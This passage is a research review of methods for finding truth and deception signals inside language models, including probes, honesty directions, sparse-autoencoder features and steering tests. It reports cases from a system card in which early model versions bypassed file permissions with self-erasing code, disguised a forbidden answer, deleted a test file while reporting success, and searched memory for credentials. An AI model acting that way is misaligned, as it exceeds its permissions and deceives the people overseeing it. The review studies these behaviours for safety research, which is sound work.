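Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for all others. Every pair is then consistent and confident, as the loss requires, but the answers depend only on whether an animal is mentioned. They also proved that, once the loss is corrected for a bias towards low probabilities, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers. The conversion replaces p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ wherever the answer has to change.

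These proofs allow any kind of probe, but CCS uses a linear one, which limits the properties it can find. Suppose an activation contains a property z of the question and the answer word a separately, as zu + av, where u and v are directions. Subtracting the averages removes av and leaves the same vector for both texts, so a linear probe must give them equal probabilities. Its lowest possible loss is then 0.2, at p₊ = p₋ = 0.4. The loss can get close to zero only if the model has combined the property with the answer in its activations, just as a linear probe for source faithfulness needs the product of text and answer. Truth and agreement with somebody's opinion are both combinations of this kind.

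Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that CCS finds such combinations in practice. Their main examples use Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and positive or negative film reviews. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, after the review and the proposed answer. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at judging the reviews. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with perfect accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

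A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. All the unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. After that introduction, Alice's answer is the natural way to complete "I think it is", so the probes may have been detecting the most likely continuation. That would still be a failure, because CCS is meant to find the truth even when the model is likely to write something else. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may not represent Alice's belief at all, since they could just be detecting whether her opinion and the answer are the same word.

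In another experiment, worked examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except for those about companies, which she always misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text being classified. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though they classified other texts well. The simpler methods still classified the company texts accurately.

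Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, although such an instruction should not change the model's knowledge. The differences between prompts were less systematic in other models.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained information about the correct answer. CCS did not find it because something else was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the answer word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues' results fit this account. When they ignored the consistency rule and took the direction along which the paired differences varied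 most, accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS.

Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They also expect adding more rules of logic to the loss would not solve the problem, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. This is a strong objection to relying on consistency alone, though it doesn't rule out combining consistency with a few labels or with tests of behaviour.

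### Contrasting honest and dishonest instructions

Zou and colleagues labelled the instruction the model received instead of the truth of a statement. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and presented each one twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded an activation at each word of the statement, subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under the other, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. Using this direction, they could identify the instruction in new examples more than 90 per cent of the time.

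The model's reply was the same true statement under both instructions, so false words in the reply cannot explain this result. But the 90 per cent figure does not measure lie detection, because the model did not write a lie under either instruction. A direction that tracked only the instruction would do equally well.

Zou and colleagues therefore tried scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. The direction's scores differed visibly between a reply where the model admitted copying homework and one where it falsely denied killing someone. The replies also differ in subject and seriousness, so the comparison is only suggestive.

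Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers. In one test, the model played a student whose teacher had lost the record of the student's D-minus. The detector responded more strongly when the model claimed a B-plus than when it reported the real grade. But it also flagged the words "say that I did better" in the honest reply, where the model was explaining why it would not lie. The researchers acknowledge that the detector responds to thinking about lying as well as to lying.

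Zou and colleagues changed what the model asserted by adding or subtracting the honesty direction. When asked for a fact about the world, the model correctly said that Mount Everest is the highest mountain. After they subtracted the direction, it said that the highest mountain was in the United States. When the prompt told the model to lie, adding the direction made it answer truthfully. They report success in all the cases they tried.

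They also used TruthfulQA to compare several ways of reading or changing Llama 2 chat models. The standard method picks the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. A second method asks the model to rate how truthful each answer is. A third reads a truthfulness direction. They found this direction from unlabelled question-answer pairs and used a few labelled examples to choose its layer and sign. The last two columns show accuracy under the standard method after steering the models towards honesty.

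| Model | Standard | Model's ratings | Truthfulness direction | Fixed steering vector | New vector for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.2% | 34.1% | 47.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% | – | – |

Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the standard method and the truthfulness direction to dishonesty. For the larger models, the ratings suggest a milder explanation, which is that a model can find a popular misconception likely as text but not endorse it when asked. Asking the 13B model to rate the answers closes most of its gap. The 7B model's gap is harder to explain this way, since its ratings were barely better than its standard answers.

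The best steering method ran each question twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the activations. Because only the instruction changed, that difference is the effect of the instruction. Zou and colleagues found that prompting the model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, so steering did more than repeat the request. Even so, the vector may promote whatever the model does when told to be truthful, which could include being cautious or avoiding popular sayings.

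Von Klinski and colleagues found that Zou and colleagues' honesty direction usually ranked wrong answers that obeyed the instruction above correct answers that disobeyed it. This finding would also fit a direction tied to the instruction. A better way to isolate honesty would be to keep the instruction the same and compare replies in which the model lies with replies in which it doesn't.

### Finding and naming SAE features

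Training an SAE requires neither truth labels nor contrasting prompts. If every learned direction has length 1, the training loss for an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ is

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). An SAE with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it exactly with one feature at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. An SAE with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would need two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Training therefore tends to give a common combination of directions its own feature. The loss has no term for truth or honesty, so a researcher has to search the trained SAE for features that seem relevant.

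Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance could contain concepts the SAEs missed.

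To find features for a concept, researchers ran prompts that involved it and kept the features that were active on all of them. They often excluded features also active on comparison prompts without the concept. They then read the texts that activated each remaining feature most strongly, with help from labels written by a language model.

Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the label of each of four simple features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The texts with the strongest activations fitted very well, which shows that the concept is present when the feature is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. A deception feature that failed this second test would be inactive during some lies.

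A label may also describe what the text is about rather than what the model is doing. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists one in Llama-3.1-8B with the label "expressions related to honesty and truthfulness". If the label is right, the feature should be active on "Honesty is the best policy", even when a liar says it, but need not be active on the lie "I was at home all evening". The label, which GPT-4o mini wrote, is hard to check because the page shows no text on which the feature is active, and the words the feature promotes most include "itself", "wing" and "Ronald".

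### Deception and honesty features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found features that they labelled secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding time while hiding one's strength. The texts that activated these features most were largely about people and companies. For example, the treacherous-turn feature was active on a complaint about platforms that introduce advertisements once they become dominant. Such texts show that the model represents betrayal as a topic, which is unsurprising because its training data contains many stories about it.

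Steering gave evidence that the secrecy feature can affect behaviour. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, holding it at a chosen strength while the model ran. When they set it to five times the highest strength observed in the texts they examined, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Because this strength was outside the observed range, the experiment doesn't show that the feature causes lies in ordinary use.

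In their best-known example, they asked Claude, without steering, to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although it could not erase text still in its prompt. Just before this reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Its top examples included people describing themselves as "torn" or in a "quandary". Clamping this feature to twice its maximum strength made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not really forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

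So the model could give the correct answer without any new information. Its original answer may not have been a lie, because the model may have been playing along with an impossible request. The conflict feature is also a poor candidate for a lie detector, since honest people face dilemmas too. Since two features with different labels both corrected the answer, the experiment doesn't show that either one normally controls whether Claude tells the truth. Comparing them with many other features, across many requests, would help settle this.

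Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and write that their results do not show that any feature is useful for safety. They suggest asking when the features activate rather than drawing conclusions from their existence.

They also report an advantage over simpler methods. When they subtracted activations on the same few positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature, they could not interpret the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. This comparison covers only a few concepts and very small sets of examples, so it provides little evidence about probes trained on thousands of labelled statements.

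### Features for names the model knows

A model can avoid some falsehoods by recognising what it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for this recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Sorting names this way requires an answer key, but the labels describe what the model can recall, not whether a statement is true.

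They gave each SAE feature a score for detecting known names:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the highest-ranked, which excluded any that worked only for films or only for cities. In the 2B model, the known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men".

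Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 test questions. The model also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had declined to give Wilson Brown's date of birth but gave a date after steering. Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of ten random features at the same strength. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

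A second intervention gives better evidence that the model uses the unknown-name direction. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the 2B model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction, refusals fell sharply. Part of the mechanism involves attention components in later layers that normally fetch facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to that position. The features came from SAEs trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal for refusals.

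A feature can respond to a topic and still carry information about the model's own likely errors. In a first-generation Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated questions the model would answer wrongly from those it would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on reports that someone's condition "was not disclosed" or that a fire's cause "remains under investigation".

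Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A logistic probe scored 0.887 and a difference of means scored 0.859, but the uncertainty was too large to show that either was better than the feature. The recognition signal was again strongest in the middle layers.

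The effect on behaviour did not carry over, as steering with the single feature failed to make the model better at refusing when it should. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3 per cent of the SAE's total, which had a much larger effect than removing 200 random features. But when another language model graded the answers, wrong answers about known names had risen from 62 to 77 per cent, while correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to none. Vicentino concludes that the intervention made the model invent answers instead of improving its calibration, and that having a larger effect than random features is not enough to establish what a set of features does.

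The model's low starting accuracy makes even that conclusion harder to interpret. If it correctly answered only 8 per cent of questions about supposedly known names before the intervention, it had few correct answers to lose. Single-feature steering may have failed because of the model's larger size, its training in reasoning, the new SAE or the steering strength. The result still shows that a feature can classify names well in a new model without giving researchers the same control over its answers.

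### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic used SAE features to examine cases where the model had misbehaved while carrying out tasks. It screened transcripts from training by flagging those where a chosen feature was unusually strong, then discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Features with labels such as "deception" are therefore too broad to detect misbehavior on their own.

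The cases most relevant to honesty came from early versions of the model.

| What the model did | Features active at the time | Steering on these features |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code to bypass file permissions, which then erased itself | Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | None reported |
| Submitted an answer it had been told not to look up, and disguised how precisely it knew it | Cheating; avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation | None reported |
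| Deleted a test file, then reported success without mentioning it | Self-aware rule breaking | None reported |
| Searched a running program's memory for login credentials | Unsafe and risky code | Reduced the search in both directions |

The forbidden answer first appeared by accident, through a database search that was too broad. No worrying features were active while the model wrote that search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer was visible. The model then widened its confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". It wrote this phrase in its reasoning, so a reader could have caught the deception without looking at any features.

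The features may have added more in the case of the self-erasing code. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the deletion, that it would keep later file comparisons clean, while features for manipulation and concealment were active. A tool that Anthropic used to translate activations into sentences also described the deletion as a cleanup "to avoid detection", though Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details.

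Another case shows that an active secrecy feature doesn't establish dishonesty. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a way for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the translation tool described the model as treating its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

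Anthropic tested the feature for unsafe and risky code by steering. Weakening it made the model stop considering the credential search and use ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features carry both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative association with it. Strengthening a deception feature therefore may not always make a model more deceptive, even though strengthening the secrecy feature made Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie.

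In a separate experiment, Anthropic suppressed directions related to being tested or monitored, which it had found by contrasting prompts. Average scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The experiment tested whether the model's honesty depends on recognising a test, but did not show whether the concealment features contributed to the cover-ups.

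## Changing truth directions to see whether answers change

If a model uses a truth direction v, adding v to its activations on a false statement should make it more likely to call the statement true, and subtracting v from its activations on a true statement should make it more likely to call the statement false.

The effect should also be larger than that of steering along random directions, which can have a considerable effect too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction always flipped more yes-or-no answers than steering at right angles to it, though the right-angle vectors also flipped some, especially in smaller models. Finally, the output has to stay coherent, because steering that makes a model produce nonsense also changes its answers.

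### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-2. Each prompt contained two statements translating Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. They added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if the statement was false, and subtracted the direction if the statement was true. Most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so a direction specific to those subjects should have had little effect on how the model labelled Spanish translations.

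They measured how far each shift moved the model's label. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. For false statements,

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, the gap is 1.4. A shift that raises D for false statements to 0.1 has increased it by 0.7, so the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. At an effect of 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones.

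| Direction trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
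| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Many of these effects are large and go the predicted way, which is good evidence that the model's labels depend on something along these directions. But a probe's accuracy did not reliably predict the size of its effect. The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet in the smaller model the difference of means had far more effect than the other two. Adding "smaller than" sentences made the probes more accurate on Spanish but weakened the intervention in the smaller model.

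Part of the gap between methods may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction by its probe's average scores, so the shift for the difference of means is v itself, while the shift for a logistic probe at an angle φ to v has length |v| cos φ. At 80 degrees, that is only 17 per cent of v's length.

Logistic probes may also pick up features that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. It takes the part of one person's activation that lies along a direction and copies it into another person's activation. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts for the second person should move towards the first person's. The paper reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail such tests.

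In the last row of the table, a direction that separates probable from improbable text had nearly as much effect on false statements as some truth directions, even though its probe was bad at classifying truth in general. This may be because truth and probability are closely linked in these Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on their negated versions, where the link reverses, would help check this.

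### Inference-time intervention

Marks and Tegmark changed a one-word label. A few months earlier, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had tried to make a model's free-form answers more truthful by intervening on attention heads, the parallel components of each attention layer. The method has five steps.

1. Join each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record the output of every head at the last word.
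2. Train a linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs and test it on the rest. In LLaMA-7B, many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find a truthful direction θ of length 1, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new word.

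The strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing K and α, so they tried a range of values. The intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent in Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. It also produced smaller gains on three other benchmarks.

A model can score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues therefore also multiplied the truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model that was truthful 80 per cent of the time and informative 50 per cent of the time would score 0.4. They found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. The directions may partly promote caution, or a suspicion of popular sayings, since both the training pairs and the main test came from questions designed around misconceptions. Li and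 colleagues make no claim about what steering does to the model's representations.

Probes on LLaMA-7B were 40 percentage points more accurate than its written answers, which suggests that the model contains information about truth that its answers don't reflect. But that comparison exaggerates the gap, because the probe only has to classify a supplied answer, which is easier than writing a true one from scratch. The average question comes with 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so always choosing "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

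### Small effects from specific and general directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B towards truth on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, using the specific and general directions they had separated by repeated erasure. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Ying and colleagues measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

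The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7 per cent. Effects this small would mean little unless random directions had even smaller effects.

The changes were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering had almost no effect where the model favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions strengthened correct preferences by making the wrong answer less probable, without changing the probability of the correct answer.

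Ying and colleagues think the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to SimpleQA. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. A test in which users press the model to agree with them might favour the general direction.

### Which of a probe's features affect the answer

A direction can affect answers even if the model uses only part of what the probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined those parts separately in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded the activation just before it wrote "True" or "False". Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction still separated true statements from false ones in these activations, with an AUROC of 0.98.

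Tiwari and colleagues then used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the probe's reading into parts. If w is the probe's direction, its score is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

apart from a constant. They ranked the features twice. The first ranking used the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, although chance would have produced fewer than one.

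Next, they removed three kinds of feature by subtracting each one's contribution fd from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random sets flipped 1 per cent. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so it had not broken down. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent, a much narrower gap.

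They also compared other ways of choosing 16 features.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
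| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The second row accounts for how active each feature is. A feature with w·d = 2 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.2 to the probe's score, while one with w·d = 0.5 and a strength of 10 adds 5. Choosing features by their contribution used no information about the model's answers, but it had nearly three times the effect of choosing them by alignment alone, so judging features by the probe's weights alone was the weak method. The paper's title is too strong for its results, because removing the whole truth direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, and the features that contributed most to the probe's scores also affected the model's answers.

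These interventions did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. About 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" ones.

Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which implies that 74 answers became wrong and 16 became right. At least 70 of the changes to "False" must then have been on true statements. Removing evidence of truth should make a model less likely to call true statements true, so the result fits the interpretation of these features. The intervention also made the model follow the instruction to answer incorrectly more often. To restore honesty, an intervention would have to act on whatever makes the model answer "False" to a true statement.

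### Models playing a scholar of 1500

A persona can make a model assert falsehoods without any instruction to answer incorrectly. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41 to 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the persona. The truth probes' readings on these falsehoods also shifted towards "true".

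Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. It should have removed most of the effect if the persona produced those answers by changing what the model represents as true. For example, if a persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction in its effect would still leave the share at about 57 per cent. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning, instead of a prompt, induced the persona.

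Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model writes its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect. The activation at that position determines the answer, so the model certainly uses information about the answer there, yet the probe's direction missed most of what the model uses. This weakens the conclusion one can draw from the first result, because the truth directions could have missed most of a truth signal in the same way.

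Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in these four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. It would also help to compare falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected, as *when role playing do models believe what they say* does. A model that affirmed both kinds would just be saying "true" more often, without adopting the character's beliefs.

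### Removing a falsehood from an Italian model

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied falsehoods that come from the user. They gave Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch mostly on Italian and English, false versions of 25 facts, presented in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood, as in one about the population of "London, capital of France", the model answered as if it were true for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model did so for one to four of them.

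To see whether the model still represented the correct answer, Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into a score for each word the model might go on to write. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers they could check, the correct word was among the ten highest-scoring words somewhere in layers 19 to 29. They reran these 25 prompts, each time removing one direction at every position in those layers. Two people who didn't know which direction had been removed graded the outputs from the runs that removed the false word's direction or a random direction.

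| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Outputs changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 | 22 |
| The correct word | 0 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| A linear truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Removing the false word also made three answers worse. Even so, 11 corrections against none is strong evidence that the choice of direction mattered, at least for questions that assume something false, which made up 18 of the 25 prompts.

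The probe in the last row was trained to separate true premises from false ones on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Davide and Collovà conclude from its failure that decodability does not imply control over what the model writes. This is true in general, but their experiment was unlikely to show anything else, because they removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was about 61 per cent. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, at 77 per cent.

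Removing the direction was also the wrong operation for the purpose. If the direction encodes that a premise is false, removing it takes away information the model could use to correct the premise. Pushing the activations towards "false premise" would be a fairer test of whether the model can use this signal.

Removing the false word's direction simply makes that word hard for the model to write. When Davide and Collovà removed the correct word's direction for 116 answers that had been right, the word disappeared from 99. The model still wrote a sentence, but one answer now attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The 11 corrections therefore show that the model often had the right answer available once the wrong word was blocked, but they don't identify a representation of truth.

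### How positive and negative results can both stand

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Marks and Tegmark's prompts give the model a complete statement to label as true or false, so a signal for the statement's truth is enough. A model answering a SimpleQA question has to produce a name, which a truth direction doesn't contain. At best, the direction can help the model choose between candidate names it already has. This fits the small effects Ying and colleagues found, but it can't explain Ghosh's result, because those models were also judging statements.

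Results may also differ because steering adds to a direction while ablation removes it. Suppose a model stores the truth of a statement twice, as a and b, each equal to 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and answers "true" when a + b is above 0. For a true statement, ablating a by setting it to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays the same. Steering a by subtracting 3 makes the sum −1, so the answer changes. The model uses a in both cases, but only steering reveals this. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features for a model's personas, prefers steering to ablation for this reason. It also warns that steering takes activations outside their normal range, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature.

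An ablation may also be incomplete. Tiwari and colleagues removed directions at a single layer, so later layers may have restored part of the signal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up answers under pressure. To prevent such restoration, it removes the capitulation direction at three points in every layer. It also repeats the procedure in a model where the direction had failed earlier validation. If behaviour changed there too, the ablation would probably be causing general disruption.

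Steering can fail to change an answer because the steering strength α is too small. In the invented two-dimensional model that answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 4, steering the fifth statement at α = 0.3 brings the probe's score to its threshold but raises h₁ + h₂ only to 3.9, so the answer doesn't change. A researcher who tried no larger α would wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect.

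*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows how to guard against this mistake. Before interpreting its steering results, it tested the method by pushing towards a different candidate at the position where the model writes its answer. This should have changed the model's answers, but it changed none of 400, so the paper draws no causal conclusion in either direction. Davide and Collovà's test on 116 correct answers was the same kind of check for the directions of words. It did not cover the probe's direction, so the result of 0 out of 25 could mean that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, or that the ablation left most of that information in place.

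## Tests on models that say what they do not believe

When a model makes an honest mistake, its answer matches its own view, so an observer cannot tell which of the two a probe is reading. In a lie, the answer and the view differ. The yielding model calls 91 prime but represents it as composite, so a probe for its view should give "91 is prime" a low score, while a probe for what it is about to say should give it a high one.

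This test works only if the researcher already knows what the model represents as true. If the model represents 91 as prime, a probe that correctly reports this will appear to have missed a lie. The same problem affects the finding that truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, because a model that switches to an expert's answer may have come to represent that answer as true.

### Establishing what the model believes

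*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false answer may be a conditioned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may link the name to wrong answers without trying to make Alice believe anything.

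A model may also be playing a part. One test prompt casts it as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing fiction. Ghosh's scholar of 1500 is a similar case.

A prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore not be a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

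*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The prompt may state the fact clearly, for example in a tool's output. The model may answer differently without pressure, as in the MASK benchmark. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact. These standards are sensible, though Gemini's case shows that pressure in a prompt can replace a belief as well as hide it.

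### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. After each prompt they inserted a true fact as the model's reply, so the training data contained no lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the method at the UK AI Security Institute. In their version, the inserted fact stops five words before its end, which leaves room for a true or a false ending. The probe learns from the last five tokens and scores a new reply by averaging over all the reply's tokens.

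The test scenarios included role-play and insider trading. In the trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, the probe flagged at least 96 per cent of deceptive ones.

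Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that detection rate only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. After they corrected this, detection on the role-play test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

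Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe responds partly to whether a scenario is related to deception, not only to whether the reply is deceptive. The training pairs make this likely, as they did for Zou and colleagues' honesty direction. Smith and colleagues also question the trading test. Its prompt gives the bot a name and an elaborate persona, so the model may take the prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest character.

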